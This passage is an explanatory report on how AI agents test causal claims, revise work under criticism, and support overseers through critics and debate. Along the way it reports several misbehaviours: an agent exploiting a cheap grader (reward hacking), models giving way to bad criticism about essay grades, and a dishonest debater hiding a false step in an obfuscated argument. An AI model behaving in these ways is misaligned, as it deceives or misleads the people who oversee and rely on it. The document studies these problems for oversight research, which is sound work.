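She compares the columns to find the effect of the timeout. Lengthening it cuts the failure rate by 90 − 85 = 5 points with the lock present and by 5 − 0 = 5 points without it, so the average is 5. With so few runs, each average has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. The lock clearly has a large effect. The timeout may have none, and is unlikely to change the failure rate by more than about 16 points.

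The job still failed in 17 of 20 runs with the longer timeout, so the critic's claim passes this test but the author's recommendation does not. The author can reply that the new timeout was still too short, but that is a different claim, which the engineer can test by setting a timeout longer than the other program ever holds the lock.

The engineer needed all four combinations because the effect of one cause can depend on another. Suppose only 1 run in 20 had failed with the lock present and the long timeout. Lengthening the timeout would then have cut the failure rate by 85 percentage points with the lock and by 5 without it. Both agents would have named a real cause, and either change would have fixed most of the failures. If she had tested the longer timeout only with the lock removed, she would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

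The experiment shows what tends to happen, but the agents were also arguing about one particular night. If that night was like the test runs and the percentages are about right, the engineer can use simple counting to estimate how likely each change was to have prevented the failure. Of 100 runs with the lock and the short timeout, 90 fail. Without the lock, only 5 of the 100 would fail, so removing it would have prevented at least 85 of the 90 failures, or 94%. With the lock and the longer timeout, 85 would fail and 15 would succeed, so the longer timeout would have prevented between 5 and 15 of the 90 failures, or 6% to 17%. The lock was very probably to blame, and the author's fix would probably not have saved that night's job.

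### Putting the questions to a simulator

An agent can also choose what to vary, as the engineer did. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system in which a language model runs experiments in a simulator before explaining why a self-driving vehicle acted as it did. Conventional planning programs control the vehicles, so the language model is explaining another system's behaviour, as a critic would.

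A user might ask why vehicle 0 changed lanes to the left. The language model receives a description of what happened and can send the simulator four kinds of query. "What" only observes what a vehicle was doing at a given time. "What if" changes what a vehicle does from a given moment, "remove" takes a vehicle out from the start, and "add" puts a new one in. The simulator runs the scene with the change, and software turns the result into text. The model drafts an explanation and sends another query, for up to ten rounds or until it decides it has enough information.

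In this example, vehicle 1 had cut in front of vehicle 0 and was slowing down to turn. When the model removed vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stayed in its lane. When the model kept vehicle 1 and made vehicle 0 stay in its lane, vehicle 0 did worse on safety, separation and efficiency. The final explanation was that vehicle 1 had blocked vehicle 0's path and slowed it down. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 gave a plausible but almost opposite explanation, that vehicle 1 moved ahead and created space for vehicle 0 to change lanes.

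Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten driving scenarios, each with up to five vehicles and up to three questions. Another model, Claude 3.5, rated each explanation from 1 to 5 against one written by the researchers. It also used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. In each cell below, the first figure is for the model with the description alone and the second is for the same model with AXIS.

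| Model | Correctness (1 to 5) | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for every model, by at least 7.7%, and goal prediction improved for four of the five. Next-action prediction improved for two and got worse for three. With no explanation, Claude correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of next actions, so most of the explanations written without the simulator did little or nothing to help it predict goals.

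These gains are less secure than they look, partly because the margins of error (about 0.3 points for correctness and 10 percentage points for the predictions) are as large as many of the differences. AXIS also had several attempts at each question, whereas the model working alone had no rounds to choose from. Gyevnár and colleagues reported the AXIS explanation from whichever round the judge had scored best on correctness and preference. No people took part, and the researchers call for a study with human readers.

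The failures are more informative about how agents test causal claims. In two scenarios, another driver behaved irrationally. The models seemed to assume that everyone obeys the rules of the road, never tried making a vehicle behave irrationally, and mostly left the odd behaviour out of their explanations. In three others, a building or another obstacle hid a vehicle. The models had been told that hidden vehicles might be present, but they either missed them or treated every other vehicle as hidden. An experiment can only test causes that someone thinks of varying.

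A simulator can also be wrong. The vehicles in this study existed only in simulation, and real drivers might not behave like simulated ones, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a real road. Likewise, if the test machine in the payments case holds a tenth of the real data, the other program might finish in a tenth of the time and release the lock early. The longer timeout would then seem to work in every run, and the experiment would support the wrong agent.

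### When nobody can run the work again

Some work can't be repeated even in a simulator, and some would take too much effort to repeat routinely. An agent may have deleted the records that caused an error, or given advice that a company has already followed. Sumner could in principle find out how much his critics contributed to the Bun port by repeating it without them, but that would take dozens of copies of Claude another 11 days.

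The remaining option is to reason from records, using assumptions about what influences what. Statisticians have methods for this, and one agent may catch another's mistakes in applying them. Vamosi and Forkert tested whether debate helps, using CLadder, a set of 10,112 yes-or-no questions at Pearl's three levels. Each question states what influences what and gives the relevant probabilities, and a program computed the correct answers. Some questions use nonsense words, such as "zory affects gwet", so that models can't answer from general knowledge.

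One model answers first, with a short rationale and a statement of its confidence. The second reads these, but not the first model's longer private reasoning, and looks for errors. If it agrees, the answer stands. If not, the first model can defend or change its answer, and the second then has a last chance to respond. There is no judge. The models, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, each had 32 billion parameters.

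| Accuracy | Qwen3 before | Qwen3 after | DeepSeek-R1 before | DeepSeek-R1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | 93.8% | 96.2% | 90.7% | 94.6% |
| Doing | 89.8% | 93.5% | 77.3% | 89.1% |
| Imagining | 71.5% | 80.4% | 67.9% | 80.0% |
| All questions | 84.2% | 89.4% | 78.0% | 87.5% |

After debating, both models were more accurate than either had been alone, so the gain can't come only from the weaker one deferring to the stronger. Both improved most on questions about what would have happened otherwise. When the models disagreed, debate turned wrong answers into right ones far more often than the reverse.

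It is less clear what persuaded the models. They were generally as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, yet each was more likely to concede when its opponent was more confident. Vamosi and Forkert had told the models to be confident, and could not tell whether confident replies contained better arguments or whether the stated confidence itself had an effect. DeepSeek-R1 often gave almost no argument, and 22.6% of its replies in debate were 100 characters or shorter. The study also did not compare debate with having a model recheck its own work. Because CLadder appeared in 2023, both models may have seen its questions during training.

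CLadder's questions state what influences what, so the models only have to reason correctly from that. Establishing those influences is the hardest part of most real disputes, and it is what the payments agents disagree about. A debate could expose an error in the critic's arithmetic, but if the records don't show whether the month's extra data caused both the lock and the failure, neither agent can settle the question by arguing more carefully.

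### Which argument decided the outcome

Removing something to see what changes also works on a discussion. In *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), several copies of a language model act as experts. Each proposes an answer, and they then support or attack the proposals and each other's arguments. A coordinating model gives every argument a starting score between 0 and 1. The program arranges the arguments under each proposal as a tree and updates the scores from the bottom up. A supporting argument raises the score of whatever it is attached to, and an attacking argument lowers it. The proposal with the highest final score wins.

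To find out how much an argument x mattered to a proposal m, the program cuts the link between x and whatever it supports or attacks, and calculates the score again:

impact of x = score of m with x − score of m without x

A positive impact means that the argument helped the proposal, and a negative one means that it hurt.

Suppose the proposal to lengthen the timeout starts with a score of 0.5. One argument supports it (the log ended in a timeout error, 0.6) and one attacks it (the lock would still be there, 0.8). ARGORA's default rule, DF-QuAD, moves the score towards 0 if the attack is stronger and towards 1 if the support is stronger, in proportion to the difference. The attack is stronger by 0.2, so the proposal's score falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4. The rival proposal, to remove the lock, also starts at 0.5 and has no arguments for or against it, so it keeps its score and wins.

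Without the attack, the first proposal would rise to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and win. The impact of the attack is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and it decided the outcome. Without the supporting argument, the proposal would fall to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1. The impact of the support is therefore 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, but the proposal would have lost with or without it.

Unlike a model's account of why it reached a verdict, this can't misreport how the program chose the winner, because the program used this calculation to choose it. An overseer can use it to decide which argument to check first. But the calculation depends only on the scores and the links. If the critic had invented the lock and the coordinating model had still scored its objection at 0.8, every number above would be the same. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are internal to the system and don't show whether its decision fits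 "external reality".

To address this, Jin and colleagues have the coordinating model read a summary of the discussion, without the scores, and give its own confidence in each proposal. If it is sufficiently confident in a different winner, and cutting a single link would make that proposal win without changing the other scores much, the program switches to it. This adds a second opinion, but from a model that read the same discussion and checked nothing outside it. Under the default rule, the switch changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point on any of the seven benchmarks.

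Before any switching, three GPT-4o-mini experts did better than the best of four simpler methods on four of the seven benchmarks, equalled it on one and did worse on two. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where the experts' accuracy was 88.2% and the best simpler method's was 82.6%. Two of the simpler methods took a majority vote among three answers, but the researchers used the model's least random setting, so the three answers were probably much alike, which would make the vote a weak comparison. When the experts disagreed, the scoring corrected more errors than it introduced on every benchmark except one, which tests tracking where objects are in a story.

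## How an agent uses criticism to revise its work

Suppose the engineer sends the payments agent her test results and the critic's message about the lock, and the agent now has to change its proposal. Systems in which language models revise their work mostly follow the same loop. An author writes a draft, a critic says what is wrong with it, and the author uses the draft and the critique to write a new version. Some systems also screen the critique before the author acts on it, because a mistaken objection can be worse than none. A stopping rule ends the loop, for example when the critic has no more objections or after a fixed number of rounds.

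One ambitious design gives a very capable model a set of approved textbooks on subjects such as physics, rationality and ethics. The model drafts a plan and explains why it is the best one. It then reads a textbook, criticises the plan using that book's theory, revises the plan and goes on to the next book. It discards any critique that is trivial or forced, since otherwise it might never finish. It stops once it has gone through the whole set without changing the plan.

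The design assumes that a plan conforms to a theory if it has survived criticism in the theory's terms, but this may be false. People do align their views by talking, but perhaps mainly through fairly simple remarks about what someone has done, and much less through theoretical objections to elaborate plans. The stopping rule doesn't help, because it only shows that the model has run out of objections, and a model that misunderstands the ethics textbook may do so just as quickly as one that understands it.

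### What a revision gains and loses

Revision can also make good work worse. Let a be the share of answers that are right at the start, c the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

accuracy after revision = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

gain = (1 − a) × c − a × s

Suppose an author gets 70 of 100 tasks right, and revision corrects 30% of the wrong answers but spoils 5% of the right ones. Revision then corrects 9 answers and spoils 3.5, so accuracy rises by 5.5 points to 75.5%. If it spoiled 9 of the 70 right answers, or about 13%, there would be no gain, and at any higher rate the author would do better without the critic.

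A more accurate author gives the critic fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil. If the author had started with 90 of 100 answers right, the same critic would correct 3 and spoil 4.5, and accuracy would fall to 88.5%. A critic that used to help may therefore do harm once a stronger model replaces the author, even if the critic is no worse than before.

Repeating the loop also has a limit. At the same rates, a second round would raise the first author's accuracy from 75.5% to 79.1%, and further rounds would bring it closer to c / (c + s), or 85.7%, the level at which each round spoils as many answers as it corrects. The rates would probably change, because the errors that survive the first round tend to be the harder ones.

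If only the wrong answers were sent back, revision would not spoil any correct ones, and accuracy would reach 79% after one round. Much of a critic's value therefore comes from recognising when work should not be revised.

### What makes a critique useful

When the critic does object, the objection can be bad in several ways. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, damaged critiques in three of these ways, one at a time, and measured the results. A model drafted a detailed video caption, a trained person critiqued it, and the model used the critique to revise the caption. If the new caption still had mistakes, the person had to improve the critique. This is a good check on vague critiques, which fail as soon as the model tries to use them.

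The researchers collected about 20,000 sets of a draft caption, a critique and a corrected caption, and used most of them to train an open-weight model. They then had another model make critiques inaccurate, incomplete or unconstructive, introducing one kind of fault at a time. If the original critique said that a man was wearing black, not white, the inaccurate version might say blue, not white. If a caption was already right, the model wrote an inaccurate critique that criticised it anyway. An incomplete critique left out a needed correction, and an unconstructive one said only that the man was not wearing white.

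They then tested the trained model on writing captions, picking the better of two captions (where guessing gives 50%), and writing critiques. Captions and critiques score higher when more of their short runs of words match a reference text.

| Critiques used in training | Writing captions | Recognising the better caption | Writing critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people, checked by a second person | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
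| Before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Unconstructive | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |

Inaccurate critiques did the most harm on every test. A model trained on good captions alone, with no critiques or comparisons, scored 12.0 for writing captions, so the inaccurate critiques removed nearly all of the benefit. The comparison slightly overstates the harm of inaccuracy itself, because replacing a correct point with a false one also makes the critique incomplete. The experiment measured what a model learned from thousands of critiques, and one bad critique might affect a single revision differently.

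Critiques that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote after watching the videos did about as well as the incomplete human ones (12.7, 62.0% and 26.2). The people who wrote better critiques came from a pool of more than 600 applicants. Cen and colleagues accepted about 3%, all with experience of making films, games or similar work, and trained them for a month.

### Training a critic

Few people are that skilled, so researchers also train models as critics. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a critic for mathematics. One model answers a problem, a second criticises the answer, and the first revises it. Training changes only the critic, and the obvious way to reward it is by whether the revised answer is right.

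This reward made the critic too cautious. The critic encouraged authors to keep their answers, so they changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but corrected few additional wrong answers. The researchers also tried a reward of 1 when a wrong answer became right and only 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. The critic trained with this reward pressed for changes, and authors corrected more answers but still changed some right answers to wrong ones. Each reward made the critic better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

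Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for saying correctly whether the original answer is right. In the second, its reward is

1 if the final answer is right + 0.2 if the critic's verdict was right

with a penalty for drifting too far from the critic that came out of the first stage.

With a seven-billion-parameter model as both agent and critic, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 45.7% without a critic to 58.4% with the trained one. A critic that had only learned to imitate sample critiques raised it to 51.8%. The trained critic's verdicts on these problems were right 85.2% of the time, and the imitator's 67.6%. On a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, accuracy without a critic was 63.4%. The trained critic raised it by only about two points, and the imitator lowered it to 59.5%.

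The separate first stage seems to matter less than one might expect from the argument for it. In a test with a smaller model, leaving it out reduced accuracy from 48.6% to 47.6%, while leaving out the second stage reduced accuracy to 45.9%. The second stage also rewards correct verdicts, which may be why the first is not essential.

Both stages need problems with known answers. A critic trained on such problems may also be useful on others, and there is some evidence for this within mathematics. On two sets of problems not used in training, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 89.7% on one and from 19.4% to 21.4% on the other, which was much harder. But the critic is rewarded equally for criticising an answer and for supplying a new one, so it could earn full marks by solving the problem itself and telling the author what to write. That would be no use to an author that can solve problems the critic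 can't.

### Weaker critics and stronger authors

A critic weaker than the writer may still notice that an argument skips a step or ignores a condition. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such remarks help. In one experiment, a model with 3.8 billion parameters criticised the answers of a related model with 14 billion. The stronger model's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following explicit instructions. With a different pair of models, the stronger model's accuracy on 60 competition mathematics problems rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems, although the critic could solve only 40% of the 60 on its own.

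These figures don't show that the critiques caused the gains. The researchers compared the results with those of a model that answered once, and did not test a model that revised its answer without a critique. Some of the improvement could come simply from trying again.

Another part of the study gives a hint about this. The researchers found critiques that had led the author to change a right answer to a wrong one, and others that had led to a successful correction. They reused each critique with several other draft answers to the same question. The table gives the share of questions on which at least one of four final answers was right.

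| Critique given to the author | Science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 72.3% |
| The weak critic's own for each draft | 77.3% | 84.6% |
| One that had corrected an answer | 80.3% | 86.0% |
| One that had spoiled an answer | 68.2% | 81.6% |

On the science questions, the author did worse with misleading critiques than with no critique. On the instruction tasks, it gained nine points even with misleading critiques, which suggests that most of the benefit there came from rereading the task. A model that has forgotten a word limit can notice it on a second reading, whatever the critic says. The science questions are probably the better guide for the payments agent, since a false claim about a lock could lead it away from a correct diagnosis.

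Jin and colleagues also tried to make the benefit permanent, using a method they call on-policy critique distillation. The strong model answers a question, the weak one criticises the answer, and the strong one revises it. The system keeps the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. The strong model then reads its original answer twice, once with the critique and once without. At each word, training moves the probabilities the model gives without the critique towards those it gives with the critique. In effect, the model learns to anticipate the criticism, so it no longer needs a critic when it answers. After each round of training, the strong model writes new answers for the weak one to criticise.

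Accuracy at following instructions rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% by the last round. Picking the best round by its test results overstates how well a method works, so the science result is weak. The method is also meant to help people supervise models whose work they can't check, but filtering out misleading critiques requires knowing which revised answers are correct.

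### Learning from feedback in words

A short story or research plan has no answer key, so an expert's opinion may be the best available signal of its quality. Developers have usually collected such opinions as scores or choices between two outputs, which are easy to train on but leave out the expert's reasons. In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues had a model use written feedback to improve its own outputs and then trained it to produce the improved versions directly.

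In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) instead use an expert's written feedback to train a grader. Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every output, which is far more grades than any expert could supply. A cheap model can do the grading, but the agent soon learns to produce work that the model grades highly and an expert would dislike, so its grades rise while the quality of its work falls. Ye and Benton therefore keep collecting the expert's written feedback on the agent's latest work, and use it to update the grader before training continues.

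They tried this with a small model that wrote stories and a larger one that planned experiments in AI safety. They first trained each author directly on the expert's own scores, which took on the order of 100,000 of them, and treated the result as the most that training could achieve. Each method then received a score for how much of that improvement it recovered:

share recovered = (result of the method − starting point) / (best possible result − starting point)

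The untrained cheap grader recovered 8% of the improvement for stories and 39% for research plans. With the expert's feedback in its instructions, it recovered up to 35% for each, a large gain for stories but no gain for plans. Retraining the grader on the feedback recovered about 80% for stories, with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments than direct training, and all of the improvement for plans, with 10 times fewer.

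The grader did as well with the expert's comments alone as it did with both comments and scores. When the researchers gave it only the scores, the author learned to exploit the grader within 200 training steps of every update. A plausible reason is that a grader given only scores can fit them using superficial features, such as length, whereas the comments identify the features the expert cared about.

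The "expert" was a stronger language model. Its assessments varied from one reading to the next, as a person's might, but it did not tire, and the grader may learn more easily from another model's comments than from a novelist's. Even the lightest version of retraining started with 3,000 assessments and needed another 1,500 at each update. At ten minutes a story, the first 3,000 would take a person 500 hours.

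### Ignoring good criticism

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much good feedback models fail to use. A model tried a problem, and if its answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, for some sets of problems, a full solution, but it was not allowed to reveal the answer, and a filter masked the answer if it appeared in the feedback. The first model then tried again, up to ten times. It could see all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

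Only wrong answers went back for revision, so the models could not spoil a right one. In the formula above, s was therefore zero, and the experiment measured only how many errors the models could correct. Explanations helped a good deal. One model, Llama 4 Maverick, solved 73.3% of a set of competition problems when the feedback included explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

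Even so, no model became as accurate as it would have been if it had used all the feedback. Most of the progress came in the first two to four attempts. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below that level on the competition problems, and 3 to 8 points below it on graduate-level science questions. The researchers sorted the remaining errors and found that in most cases the model had failed to act on clear, accurate feedback.

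On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that never repeated a wrong answer would be right by its fourth attempt. But the models often kept choosing the same one or two options through several rounds of feedback that said they were wrong. Forbidding earlier answers and making the models' choices more random both helped, but didn't solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the models' confidence, the complexity of the reasoning or the familiarity of the subject caused this resistance to feedback, and found that none of them explained it. Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone can't explain it either.

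More recent models may do better, though the evidence comes from an easier test. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers to difficult requests. For example, they swapped a cause and its effect, or removed the condition from a database command so that it would delete all users, not just inactive ones. A model then revised the answer, given either feedback about the error or a general request to improve it. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without. A much smaller model fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without.

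Someone else had introduced these errors, whereas the models in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues had to give up their own mistakes, which they might well make again every time they worked through the problem. That may explain much of the difference between the two results. An agent that diagnosed a short timeout from the logs may reach the same diagnosis when it rereads them, even if it has also read the critic's objection.

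Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on complaints that users had made in real conversations. Feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These figures are much less certain than those for the planted errors. An AI judge decided whether each problem had been fixed, and its agreement with a human checker was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

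The same study found that AI judges can miss the benefit of useful feedback. The researchers picked out planted errors that the larger model had fixed only when it had feedback, then asked an AI judge whether the revision made with feedback or the one made without it was better. The judge chose the corrected revision only 54.6% of the time. In the real conversations it did so 34% of the time, although the labels there are doubtful. Models also judged less accurately on requests where they needed feedback to find the error themselves. A developer who relied on such a judge might conclude that user feedback makes a system worse.

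### Giving way to bad criticism

An author can also be too ready to change their work. *My Grade is Wrong!* (Hong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from essay grading. A language model had correctly placed an essay on controlling the internet at level 1, on a scale from 0 to 2. The student replied that the marking scheme was wrong and that the essay's arguments were very strong, so it must be at level 2. The model agreed and wrote a new justification for the higher grade, which read as smoothly as the first.

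Researchers had several models grade 500 essays on four aspects, such as the use of evidence and the quality of the conclusion. Another model, playing the student, then argued against each grade. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 44.2% on evidence and from 79.8% to 40.2% on conclusions. GPT-4o mini's fell from 69.6% to 25.0% on conclusions, which is worse than picking one of the three levels at random.

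Hong and colleagues built CAELF to resist this. Two agents, one inclined to praise and the other to find fault, discuss the essay. A program then maps which of their arguments attack which others, and bases the grade on a set of arguments that don't conflict and can answer every attack on them. A student's challenge starts a new discussion and enters the map as one more argument, so asserting it forcefully shouldn't be enough to change the grade. CAELF's accuracy fell only from 79.0% to 77.0% on evidence, but from 75.8% to 62.8% on conclusions.

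But a grader can resist challenges without judging them well. The simulated student objected to every grade, right or wrong, so GPT-4o could have kept its 79.8% accuracy on conclusions, and easily beaten CAELF, by ignoring every objection. To measure judgment, we need to know how often each system kept its right grades and how often it corrected its wrong ones. The paper gives both, but most of these figures are inconsistent with the accuracy it reports. For GPT-4o's grades on conclusions, the formula above gives an accuracy of about 28% after the challenge, not the reported 40.2%.

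The models in that study are now old, but the same weakness appears in other forms in newer work. In the 2026 experiment by Jin and colleagues, misleading critiques made a stronger author less accurate than it was with no critique. In Vamosi and Forkert's debates about causal questions, models conceded more readily to an opponent that stated high confidence, although confidence poorly predicted which side was right.

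Models both resist good criticism and give way to bad criticism, perhaps partly because the tasks differ. A model that recalculates an answer can arrive at the same wrong result however often someone corrects it, whereas an essay grade rests on a judgment that a few sentences can change in either direction. In both cases, whether the criticism is true has too little influence on what the model does. Training a model to be more receptive would reduce the first failure and probably make the second worse. A fair test would therefore give a model both sound and unsound objections to the same kind of work, and measure how much more often it changed its mind for the sound ones.

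### When the author is a person

Criticism can also go from a machine to a person. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test so far, at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. A system of several language models checked reviewers' reviews of submitted papers for vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks, and suggested improvements. More than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews were eligible for this feedback.

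The system sent its comments to a reviewer only if they passed all of its automated tests. Reviewers were free to ignore the comments. Of those who received them, 27% updated their reviews, and together they adopted more than 12,000 suggestions. The updated reviews were on average 80 words longer, and researchers who didn't know which version was which found them more informative. Discussions between reviewers and authors were also longer when the reviewer had been selected for feedback.

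The random selection makes the result about discussions fairly convincing. The comparison of old and new reviews is weaker evidence because it covers only people who chose to revise, who may have been more conscientious. Reviewers were free to reject bad suggestions, which probably kept the rate of spoiled reviews low. A review can be specific, polite and long and still be wrong about the paper, so better wording doesn't show whether the reviewers judged the science more accurately.

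## Critiques and debates that help a judge who knows less

Someone who could not have found a fault may still recognise it once a critic points it out. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives an example from competitive programming. The task is to build a tree, a diagram in which every point except one, the root, hangs from another point. Each point's score is the number of points in the branch that starts with it, including itself, and the scores must add up to a given total. A model wrote a program that rejected as impossible only totals smaller than the number of points. A weaker model, acting as judge, tried the sample cases and accepted the program.

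The judge rejected the program when it also read a critic's objection. The critic had noticed that the total is lowest when all the other points are attached directly to the root. With three points, the root then scores 3 and the others score 1 each, so no tree can have a total below 5, but the program would accept a total of 3. The judge could check this objection with a small sum, although thinking of that tree took some insight.

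If the same is true of other kinds of work, critics could help people oversee systems that know more than they do. It won't be true of every objection. The engineer in the payments case can confirm in a minute that another program held a lock, but if a critic tells her that the new code will be hard to maintain, she may not know for years whether the critic is right.

### What critics miss and what they invent

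In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and Wu (2022) trained language models to critique summaries by imitating examples. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, and on most tasks they were better at criticising their own work, even though it was harder to fault.

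The same study compared how well models could tell good work from bad with how well they could describe the flaws. The results suggested that even large models may detect flaws that they do not or cannot describe. For example, a model might correctly rate a summary as poor without identifying a flaw that the judge could check.

According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the code critics that McAleese and colleagues studied in 2024 helped people find bugs in code that models had written, but they also invented problems.

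How much a judge can rely on a critic depends on how often the critic misses flaws, how often it flags sound work, and how much of the work is flawed. If 20 of 100 pieces of work are flawed, and the critic flags 70% of the flawed pieces and 10% of the sound ones, then 14 of its 22 flags are correct.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flawed** | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| **Sound** | 8 | 72 | 80 |
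| **Total** | 22 | 78 | 100 |

Only 14 of the 22 flags are right, or 64%, although the critic wrongly flags just one sound piece in ten. Of the 78 pieces without a flag, 6 are flawed, or about 8%. In general, if b is the share of work that is flawed, h the share of flawed work that the critic flags, and f the share of sound work that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

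If the author improved until only 5% of the work was flawed, the share of flags that were correct would fall to 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.095), or 27%. The critic would be no worse than before, but nearly three in four of its flags would be false alarms, and a judge might reasonably stop reading them.

A judge who rejects every flagged piece loses 8 sound ones. If she can check each objection reliably, she keeps those 8 and makes 22 checks instead of 100. But she will still accept the 6 flawed pieces that the critic missed, however carefully she checks the flags. A second critic would help if its errors were unrelated to the first one's. Together they would miss about 2 flawed pieces but raise about 15 false alarms. Two copies of the same model would probably miss many of the same flaws.

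Counting flags also makes critics look better than they are, since a critic can flag a bad piece of work for the wrong reason. If it objects to the longer timeout because the setting has the wrong name, its flag counts as correct, but the job still fails after an engineer fixes the name.

### Debate and consultancy

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to give AI systems a reason to expose each other's errors. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who may know much less decides between them. Only one can win, so each gains by finding the other's mistakes. Developers can use the verdicts to train the debaters, or a person can read a debate before making a decision.

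Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for one answer. In many experiments they choose at random whether that answer is right or wrong, so a judge who always believes the consultant is right half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human ratings, where nobody argues against the system and it earns a reward if its answer convinces the rater.

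Debate should favour the truth if it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A debater with a false answer has to defend every part of its case, while its opponent only has to show that one part is wrong. The opponent can also steer the dispute towards a question the judge can settle. An argument about why the payments job failed might narrow to whether another program held the lock at 2 a.m., which the engineer can look up.

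Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) state in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that better debaters should lead to better verdicts as long as their skill at refuting arguments keeps pace with their skill at making them. If models improve faster at persuading than at refuting, more capable debaters could make verdicts worse.

Several early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes one where both debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can show the judge verified quotations from it. The judge has not read the story and would be right half the time by guessing. Debate beat consultancy in experiments of this kind, but Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note that the advantage weakens when the judge can see the text too. Some of the benefit must therefore have come from the quotations.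 The payments engineer can already open every log, so she would need the debate to help her check claims.

### Arguments too long to check

A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long that nobody can find the false step. Suppose a diagnosis has 100 steps, each 99% likely to be right, and errors in different steps are unrelated. The chance that every step is right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The opponent can then be fairly sure that the diagnosis is wrong and still find every step convincing. A judge who expects the opponent to name a specific mistake will side with the longer argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

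In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover-estimator debate. Roughly, the prover breaks its case into smaller claims, and the estimator assigns a probability to each. The estimator can therefore express doubt about the whole case without having to find the step that fails.

This is a theoretical result about how ideal players would behave. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report what they call the first full trial of the protocol, using language models trained by reinforcement learning on long texts with checkable answers. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

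### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people who already leaned towards an answer. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about technologies that few people know well. For example, participants had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and then lost interest. Each participant chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

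Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests). In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance, but people became more confident.

The evidence for debate is weaker than it looks from these figures. The study split its 507 participants over five conditions, and the percentages fit a debate group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. That group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so if its members had ignored the debate and guessed again, their accuracy would probably have risen to about 50%. Their final score was only 7.6 percentage points above that, and about 9 points above the consultancy group's. In groups this small, either difference could be due to chance.

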